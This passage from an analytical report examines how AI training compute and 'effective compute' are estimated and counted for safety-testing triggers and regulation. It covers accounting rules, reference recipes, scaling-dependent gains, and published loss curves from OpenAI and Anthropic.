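| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

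Cutting the parameters by about 30% halves the compute, because the amount of training text shrinks in proportion. Halving the ratio of tokens to parameters halves the compute again. Nesov now also suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit format rather than the faster 8-bit format he had assumed. Running a quarter of the operations at half the speed takes half the chip time, so he cut his hardware estimate from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000.

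His original assumptions were reasonable, and the revised ones are still guesses, chosen to fit the new ceiling. Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so nobody outside the company can calculate the error in an estimate for a particular one. Nesov points out that "most" allows for larger runs, and he thinks Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26.

Other ways of estimating training compute have similar weaknesses. A commenter on *my picture of the present in ai*, another LessWrong post, guessed that Claude Mythos has about 10 trillion total parameters because a model of that size would suit the memory of the Google chips that Anthropic probably planned to run it on. The commenter estimated that 800 billion to 1.2 trillion of them are active. Someone asked in reply why a leading developer would still activate about one parameter in eight when the open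 model Kimi K2 activates only one in 30. Of 10 trillion parameters, one in eight is 1.25 trillion and one in 30 is about 330 billion, so estimates of training compute for the same amount of text would differ almost fourfold, even if the guess about memory were exactly right.

Estimates based on cluster size are no more reliable. Suppose an outsider learns that a company has 50,000 H100s. At 40% utilization in 16-bit format, they would perform 1 × 10^26 FLOP in two months and 2 × 10^26 in four. But the outsider doesn't know how long the run lasted or whether it used the whole cluster, and assuming the biggest model used all the chips pushes the estimate up. Epoch AI, which estimates compute for many closed models, has labelled some of its figures for OpenAI's models speculative.

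The disclosure also worried people who want international limits on AI. backslashN thought it was very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s for three months, while a run of 10^25 takes 3,200, which would be much easier to hide. Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed about threefold, so matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. They disagree about whether inspectors could find all the chips that matter. Inspectors who had found a cluster and obtained its records could measure the compute used in a small run as easily as in a large one.

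### What belongs in the total

Two honest accountants with full access could still report different figures for the same model, because they may disagree about which computation to count. backslashN cites a clarification by McCandlish that Anthropic's ceiling covers reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It is less clear whether other activities should count.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance used pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. They also argued that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a rule that included fine-tuning would require constant recounting. The argument about size is now weaker. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement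 learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining, and compute for this kind of training had been growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would soon exceed pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the parameter method. The model writes many attempts at each task before it learns from them. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on one takes six, so an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model wrote and how many it trained on. The hardware method includes the compute for both writing and training, if the utilization estimate allows for chips running less efficiently while the model is writing.

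Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", raises a different problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Counting only the student's training would make its compute look very small. A fuller count would include the compute the teacher used to generate the outputs the student learns from, and perhaps the compute used to train the teacher. But if one teacher trains five students, adding all of the teacher's compute to each student's total would count the same operations five times.

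Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use DeepSeek-V3 to show what a narrow count can leave out. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for the model, but that figure excluded the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 learned some of its abilities. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP calculated above is correct for pretraining, but it also excludes R1's training.

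Synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, can also take a lot of compute to produce. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. A recital to the EU's AI Act includes this compute in a model's total, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not.

Developers also use compute on runs that fail or that they abandon. The experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of training data, took about 34,000 chip-hours, but the whole project took about 51,000 once the researchers added preliminary work and failed jobs. One run of their largest model took only 1,700. The thirtyfold difference between that run and the whole project is an extreme case, because research projects involve more trial and error per finished model than a company's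 main training run does.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving discarded branches of development out of the count. It would also exclude recomputation, which means throwing away intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again when needed. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds about a third to the operations the chips perform, and the parameter method misses these extra operations. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions would let developers move much of their work into exempt categories. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a model, except free resources from others and work that only reduces risks to society. The developer would have to itemise and justify its figures in a report that an auditor could check.

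The choice of rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that pretraining a model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, reinforcement learning 2 × 10^25, generating synthetic data 2 × 10^25 and discarded runs 3 × 10^25:

| Counting rule | What it includes | Total | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Epoch AI's estimates | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
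| Recital to the EU's AI Act | The above and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | The above and discarded runs | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |

Regulators could avoid some of these arguments by counting compute across a whole company. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose this for rules meant to slow AI development. They would separate uses of compute that improve AI capabilities from those that don't, and err toward counting too much in doubtful cases. An inspector would no longer have to decide which model an experiment belonged to, but would still have to decide whether it was safety research or capabilities work in disguise.

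Whichever rule a regulator picks, the inspector adds up operations that chips have already performed. Every run in the example, including the discarded ones, used specific chips for a set number of hours. With the job logs and the providers' records, an inspector could calculate all four totals and should get close to the developer's results. The people who overestimated Claude's training compute had none of those records.

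## Why does the same approach fail for effective compute?

Suppose two developers each train a model on 6,400 H100 chips for three months. They publish the same architecture and parameter count, and they train on the same number of tokens. An inspector checks the job logs against the cloud providers' bills and arrives at 2 × 10^25 FLOP for both runs. But the second developer has spent two years improving its training text, and its model is much better. The reference recipe would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match the first developer's model and 6 × 10^25 to match the second's. If each developer last ran its full safety tests at an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP and must repeat them at four times that, only the second has to test again, but the inspector can't tell this from the records, which look the same for both runs.

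Effective compute also changes if the inspector uses a different reference recipe for the same model. A more recent recipe might have needed only 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the better model, which would lower that model's effective compute from 6 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are correct, and the inspector cannot use the training records to choose between them, because the chips did the same work either way.

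Effective compute compares a model with the reference recipe's performance on a chosen test. Three of the four numbers in the effective compute formula describe the reference curve, and the fourth is the new model's loss above the floor. The developer needs the new model's training compute to work out the compute multiplier, but that figure isn't in the formula. An inspector who has counted every FLOP correctly therefore still has none of the four numbers.

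Counting FLOP does give a minimum for the rise in effective compute, which is at least as large as the rise in raw compute unless the developer's recipe has got worse since its last tested model. An inspector who found a fivefold rise in raw compute could therefore challenge a claim that effective compute had risen less than 4x. If raw compute had only doubled, the inspector couldn't tell whether the claim was true, because the recipe might have become 1.1 times as efficient, for a total rise of 2.2x, or five times as efficient, for a total of 10x.

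The logs won't usually contain the comparison run either. Magic trained the largest model in its current series with 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, for about $4 million. It estimates from scaling curves that an equally capable model would cost over $100 million with the recipe for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but nobody has done that run. There might not be enough text for it, which Magic's estimate doesn't consider. On Magic's code test, its recipe is 48 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, so the DeepSeek recipe would need about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times what DeepSeek used. If the network and the text grew in equal proportion, DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens would become about 94 trillion. Somebody would have to decide whether the run could repeat text, which generally helps less than new text. A developer knows its recipes far better than an inspector does, but it also has to extrapolate to describe a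 run that never took place.

### Same architecture, different data

An inspector could learn more from a published architecture if most efficiency gains came from architecture. Patel and Han tested whether they do in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model design, including its optimizer and settings, and one public dataset. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets ranged from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended) to UltraFineWeb (a much larger collection whose makers trained a separate model to pick out useful pages).

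The researchers trained combinations of designs and datasets at five levels of compute, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Comparing their loss on one fixed text would have been unfair, because each dataset prepares a model for a different kind of text. For each newer design or dataset, they found the smallest amount of compute at which it reached the 2019 version's score, and divided the 2019 version's compute by that amount.

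At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data raised effective compute 12.0x, while six years of better model design raised it 3.7x. By these figures, a developer that kept GPT-2's design and used the 2025 data would get more effective compute from the same chips than one with the 2025 design and the 2019 data. An outsider who saw only their architectures would rank them in the wrong order. The data gain is 1.51x a year, so a three-year lead in data alone would raise effective compute about 3.4x, close to Anthropic's old fourfold trigger.

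The measurements are noisy. The design of GPT-NeoX, an open model, beat GPT-2's at the smaller sizes but did worse at 10^19 FLOP. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because such text does little to prepare them for a quiz in everyday English. Patel and Han trained each combination on their compute curves at least three times from different random starting points, but they tuned mainly the learning rate. They expect the true uncertainty about model design to be larger than their error bars.

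The researchers' two headline gains, 12.0x and 3.7x, also can't be multiplied to get the combined gain. Their product is 44x, but when the researchers compared the 2019 design and data directly with the 2025 design and data, they found a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because simply adding the effects of design and data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. That may be true of the scores, but the gains clearly overlap when measured in compute.

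The study's small scale is a bigger reservation, since 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of the size of a 10^25 run. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb some bad text without much harm. They also think newer designs have been valuable mainly for making enormous runs possible without breakdowns, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Both effects would make the study overstate data's importance for the largest models. On the other hand, the study leaves out synthetic data and material that companies commission from experts, neither of which outsiders can see.

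Evidence from somewhat larger runs also suggests a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. A factor of three could still turn a 2x rise in effective compute into a 6x rise. Nobody has published a similar comparison of the private datasets that leading companies use.

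A company can publish its raw compute and reveal little else. Magic lists the active parameters and training tokens of four rival models, but for its own it leaves both columns blank and gives only the raw compute, which is six times the product of the two. Even those two numbers would explain only a little of its gains, which it attributes to tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data.

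### One model, four references

Magic also published enough to show what a change of reference does to a single model. A chart of its progress puts its current recipe at 505 times the efficiency of V2, its recipe from late 2024. The same chart places DeepSeek V4 Pro at 5.6 times V2, Kimi K2 at 10 times and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 at 24 times. Dividing 505 by each of these gives the multiplier against that rival, and multiplying by 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP gives the effective compute of Magic's largest current model:

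| Reference recipe | Compute multiplier | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Magic's V2 | 505x | 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90x | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 50x | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Nemotron 3 | 21x | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, for the same model and training run. An outsider who heard only that the model had an effective compute of 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP might think it was far ahead of a rival at 10^26 FLOP, even if the figures differed only because the rival's developer used a better reference.

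The table assumes that each multiplier stays the same at every size of training run. If that were generally true, changing the reference would only change the unit, just as a distance that quadruples in miles also quadruples in kilometres. A company could keep its reference secret and still report a fourfold rise that would be fourfold against any other reference.

### Gains that grow with the training run

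A simple diagram in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows a new method, such as better data filtering, shifting the whole curve of capability against compute sideways by a fixed factor. But some improvements, which researchers call scale-dependent, also make the curve steeper, so their benefit depends on the size of the run. Many of the past changes that lowered pretraining loss were scale-dependent, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

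Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements by training LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. When they extended the curves to the size of notable models in 2017, the gap was about 77 times, close to the 60 times that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated from historical models.

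The gap grows because the two curves have different exponents, 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute more than doubles its advantage. If a company trained an unchanged transformer recipe on ten times as much compute, its effective compute in LSTM units would therefore rise more than twentyfold.

The same researchers found almost no such effect among transformers. Reverting four parts of the modern design changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. They treat the modern version's advantage as constant, which is reasonable for the sizes they trained. But if the small difference in exponents is real, extending the curves by a factor of ten million would double that advantage. Switching the optimizer from Adam to the older, simpler SGD also changed the exponent little.

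Researchers disagree about how common scale-dependent improvements are. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the architecture or optimizer barely affected the scaling exponent, and theoretical work suggesting that the exponent depends mostly on the data. They extrapolated their own figures for the largest models far beyond their experiments, which took a few days on eight V100 chips. They estimate that two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla team's better division of compute between model size and training data. The benefit of the new division shrinks at first as models grow and then increases, so a developer that measured it at two small model sizes could conclude that it was disappearing.

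Any claim about a multiplier must therefore include the scale at which it was measured. Davidson gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts is worth 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25 FLOP. A developer that measured the change in small experiments and applied the result to its main run would record almost no gain, even though the true gain was enough to set off a fourfold trigger by itself. Small experiments may well miss the changes that matter most. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions.

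Scale dependence also means that changing the reference can change the multiplier's growth rate as well as its unit. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last. Against ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the multiplier stays at about 2x. Against LSTMs, the multiplier for the same models grows by about 63% a year.

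A company that had to test each time its effective compute rose fourfold would have a different schedule depending on whether the reference was ordinary transformers or LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the raw compute of notable models grows 4.1x a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, effective compute would also grow 4.1x a year, and a test would come due about every twelve months. Measured against LSTMs, it would grow 6.7x a year, and a test would come due about every nine months. An inspector with complete hardware records could confirm the growth in raw compute but could not tell which schedule the company should be on.

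### When the method changes

The difference between references can be much larger if a company adopts a new kind of method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's old method has an exponent of 0.02 and its new one 0.1. The company then trains a model that cuts the loss above the floor by 5%. That improvement corresponds to 13 times as much compute on the old method's curve, but only 1.7 times as much on the new method's curve. Under a fourfold trigger, the company would have to test if it had kept the old reference, but not if it had switched to the new one.

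In a more extreme case, doubling the compute under the new method might improve a model as much as multiplying it by a thousand did under the old one. If the company kept its old reference, a fourfold trigger would go off after each 15% increase in compute, so it would be testing almost constantly. If it switched to the new method as its reference, the trigger would go off only after a fourfold increase in compute, which would improve the model as much as a millionfold increase did under the old method. Waiting that long to test would defeat the purpose of the rule.

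The old method may also stop improving. Larsen imagines LSTMs leveling off on a benchmark, so that switching to transformers counts as a millionfold gain in effective compute even though the new models are only slightly better. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the multiplier is undefined if the old method levels off below the new model's score. For the purpose of triggering tests, an undefined multiplier might reasonably count as more than 4x, but the company would have no number to report.

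Even where an estimate exists, extending the old curve this far makes it very sensitive to the exponents used. Gundlach and colleagues again changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, this time without keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP. Their estimate of the total gain by 2023 then ranged from 17 times to 2.16 million times, partly because the change also moved the curve away from the losses they had measured.

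### The choice of test

Larsen also objects that effective compute depends on the benchmark. Perplexity, which developers often use, doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning or from software that helps a model use tools and plan.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning. A company that measured effective compute by loss would find almost no increase from GPT-4o to o3, while one that used the capability scores would find an increase. To quantify that increase, the company would need to know how quickly the older recipe's score rises with compute.

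Loss is still useful to developers, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it is an average over text the developer chose. Minor architectural choices can make a model much worse at handling long documents without noticeably changing its loss on short passages. Magic measured its recipe against open models in 167 subject areas and found multipliers below one in some. It had deliberately given low priority to subjects such as local news and sport because it wants to build a model for coding and AI research. A test of only its weakest subjects could show a fall in effective compute for a recipe that was over ten times as efficient at coding.

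Larsen worries that a company could make a model do badly on the relevant benchmark and then claim that its effective compute hadn't risen. Sabotage seems unlikely, since it would probably damage a product the company wanted to sell. The company could more easily choose the more convenient of two defensible tests, and an outsider who didn't know both existed could hardly object.

Larsen prefers to drop effective compute and use benchmark scores directly. A company might promise to run its full safety tests after every five-point gain on a simple public benchmark. Outsiders could then repeat the measurement on any model they had access to. He concedes that benchmarks are easier to manipulate than FLOP counts, but argues that effective compute has the same weakness because it depends on a benchmark too. Benchmarks also stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, so the company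 would have to keep replacing them.

One reader asked Larsen why policies shouldn't just use actual FLOP, since the number of operations a training run performed is a simple fact. Larsen answered that a threshold should follow the risk as closely as possible, and raw compute misses improvements in the training recipe.

### Public and fixed references

Outsiders could avoid the secrecy by training their own reference models. They could do a series of scaling runs with OLMo-2, whose design is public, on a public dataset, and then measure companies' models against the resulting curve. Anyone with enough chips could repeat the work.

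A testing trigger depends on the ratio between two models' effective compute, and the starting point of the reference curve cancels out of that ratio. Outsiders whose recipe was far less efficient than the developer's would therefore still get the developer's ratio if they used the same test and floor and their reference curve happened to have the same exponent.

But the outsiders wouldn't know the developer's exponent, and small differences matter. Published results for transformers include exponents as far apart as 0.092 and 0.106. If the developer's reference curve has the first and the outsiders' has the second, a 4x rise on the developer's curve is a 3.3x rise on the outsiders' curve. With the Chinchilla team's exponent of 0.154, it would be 2.3x. The outsiders would conclude that no test was due when the developer concluded that one was, even though neither had made a mistake.

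Tuning could widen the disagreement. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, but a 2025 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap is very small with the right settings. If outsiders missed settings like these, their reference would be weaker than one the developer's staff had spent years tuning.

Access to the models is another obstacle. To measure pretraining loss, outsiders need the probabilities that a model gives to each piece of text, preferably before its later training. Magic compared itself only with open models because the base models for Claude, Gemini and GPT aren't openly available. For those models, outsiders would have to use the finished products' benchmark scores, which mix the effects of pretraining and later stages. This would show how a product compares with a public recipe, but the developer's claim was about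 a private recipe and a test it chose itself.

A developer could instead keep its own reference fixed. Gundlach and colleagues argue that efficiency trends mean something only against a fixed reference. Fixing the reference would also stop the company from adopting a stronger one whenever a test was about to come due. Suppose a company's effective compute has risen 5x since its last tested model. If it switched to a reference 1.5 times as efficient without recalculating the older model's figure, it would report a rise of only 3.3x.

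OpenAI has done something similar with its test, using the same text from its codebase for all 13 of the models it scored. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham could calculate from the results that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If OpenAI had changed the text, that might have caused the apparent acceleration. But outsiders can't see the text, so they have to trust OpenAI that it stayed the same and that none of it got into the training data.

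A private reference recipe would require even more trust, because it includes old training data, code and settings as well as the results of the scaling runs. If a company replaced any of these, outsiders could not tell from the published figure.

A company can have good reasons to replace its references. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, if a reference's curve reached the newest model's level when the company adopted it, the curve would have to extend to 729 times that level three years later. The company's researchers might then recommend a newer reference because they no longer trusted the old curve, or because the newer one gave a lower number. Outsiders would have no record from which to determine the reason.

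## How much can outsiders infer from published data?

Outsiders have two kinds of published evidence. Researchers have combined the benchmark scores of released models with estimates of training compute to work out how fast the industry's recipes improve. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published the pretraining loss of their models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. An outsider can use this evidence to judge whether an effective compute claim is plausible, and sometimes to put a range on it, though the range often extends from below a fourfold trigger to above it.

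### An average for the industry

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress, because nearly all older models would score zero on a test that is hard for today's. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, assuming that a model gets 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 results from 179 models. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the researchers could also compare models that had none in common. On this scale, Claude 3 Opus scored 1.67, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same approach, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

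To get from capability to efficiency, the researchers used a simple formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

- k describes how much capability a recipe gains from extra compute.
- b describes the quality of the recipe. With a higher b, a model needs less compute to reach the same capability.

Estimating k requires several models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, much like a developer's scaling runs. The researchers had enough public data for only three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

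This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because of k. The gain is fourfold with the k from LLaMA 2 and twentyfold with the k from LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, the results range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best recipes at each date instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold a year.

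One outside estimate of the annual rate of algorithmic progress assumed that a better recipe helps equally at every size of training run, because there was too little data to test this. If the largest historical gains depended on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, there may be no single annual rate to estimate. Outside estimates of closed models' raw compute are also unreliable. If an outsider puts a model's training compute four times too high, as Nesov now thinks he did for Opus 4, the model's compute multiplier comes out four times too low.

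### From the average to one model

Anthropic's 2024 statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus is a useful test case for what outsiders can do with these figures. Opus was about four months older. At sixfold a year, four months of better methods would be worth 1.8x, or 1x and 3.7x at the ends of the range. The outsider would then have to multiply by the change in raw compute, which Anthropic didn't give. If raw compute had doubled, the total could be anything from 2x to 7.4x.

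An average also hides differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous blogger, splits the ECI trend by developer. The apparent doubling in the industry's rate of progress in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, came from OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025, so anyone who applied the industry trend to Anthropic before then would have overestimated how fast its models were improving.

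The outsider can do better by comparing the two models' own scores. In the formula above, the difference in capability divided by k gives the natural logarithm of the ratio of their effective compute, with Meta's recipe as the reference. This needs no estimate of raw compute at all. The results for two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the central k and the highest and lowest family values, are:

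| Compared with Claude 3 Opus | Gain in capability score | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.14 | 2.0x | 2.3x | 3.2x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0.30 | 4.5x | 6.0x | 12x |

All three estimates for the June model are below 4x, which is fairly weak support for Anthropic's statement. If the gain in score were 0.24 instead of 0.14, the central estimate would be 4.2x, and an error of that size is easy to imagine when the ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 of each other. Anthropic also did not use Meta's recipe as its reference, and it probably did not use a mix of public benchmarks as its test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. A company that measured mainly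 code would therefore get a different answer.

By the same method, the October update was well past 4x. Judging by loss figures that Anthropic published two years later, the update seems to have improved the model through training after pretraining. Later versions of Anthropic's policy counted that training by elapsed time instead of effective compute, so passing 4x doesn't mean Anthropic missed a test.

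### The two loss curves

The first curve was OpenAI's, which Pachocki published in November 2026 with a proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they understood and could monitor their models well enough. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the current test text and GPT-4 about 0.91. 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next word fragment a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

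Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two joined straight lines to the results, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

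Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, which showed its loss falling from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November 2026, an internal model had reached 0.225, so loss had fallen roughly twice as fast since April. METR also thought Anthropic's loss had fallen faster in 2026, but the acceleration was less clear than OpenAI's. It attributed part of the difference to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

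*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss of 0.225 therefore doesn't show that its model is better than OpenAI's, which has a loss of 0.732. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) adds that both companies used their own code.

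Similar percentage falls in loss can represent very different gains in effective compute, depending on the floor, which is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows the floor for either company's text. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell by 15% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, over much the same period. If neither text had a floor, and both reference recipes had the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, each fall would be equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute. But if the floor for Anthropic's text were 0.15, its fall would be equivalent to about a 70-fold increase.

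### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

Scaling curves imply that if a company kept the same recipe and multiplied its compute by the same factor every year, the yearly drop in loss would get smaller. A sudden speed-up means the company improved its recipe faster, increased its compute faster, or changed something about the measurement.

OpenAI could also have saved up its improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Its pretraining research could still have continued, because a company can use a better recipe to reach the same loss with a smaller model, which is cheaper to run for customers. Its compute multiplier then rises while its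 effective compute, measured by loss, stays flat. If OpenAI went back to large training runs in 2026, two years of accumulated research and a big increase in compute could have shown up almost at once, even if the recipe had improved at a steady rate throughout.

This would matter a great deal for a forecast, because a company can use up a backlog only once. It would matter less for a safety trigger, because a model that is suddenly much better needs to be tested regardless of whether the research behind it is new or two years old. The raw compute of each model would help to separate these possibilities. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a short post welcoming OpenAI's data, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

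Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. He also mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer tends to produce longer fragments, so an uncorrected loss would make GPT-4o look worse than it was. That could hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later speed-up. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

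Some have also criticized the choice of text. OpenAI's staff have long used their own codebase as a held-out test because they know it isn't on the internet, where a model might have trained on it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling it "still the best thing" they have. But recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have fallen faster than their loss on other text.

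Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this objection. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix of text. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and he corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three sets of results were strongly correlated, and his main finding hardly changed when he switched between them. But results on individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI's test is a single codebase. Magic's multipliers varied widely between subjects, which also shows how far one company can depart from the general pattern.

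The fall in 2026 is probably real, given its size and the smaller speed-up at Anthropic. The factor of seven is much less certain, since it depends heavily on the flat years before 2026.

### When loss and capability disagree

The companies' loss figures do not closely match their models' scores on capability indices. Anthropic published scores for its own and OpenAI's models on the AECI, its version of the ECI. 机器之心 cautions that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so small differences between the companies mean little.

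| Model | Pretraining loss (on its own developer's code) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Effective compute did not rise from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet when measured by loss, but it rose about 11x against Meta's recipe when measured by the capability scores of Ho and colleagues. The second estimate ranges from 8x to 30x depending on the value of k. A company could have truthfully reported either result.

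GPT-4.5 and o3 are even harder to reconcile, because GPT-4.5 has lower loss, meaning it predicts text better, but o3 scores 12 points higher. Kaplan uses this to argue against a limit based on loss alone, which would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

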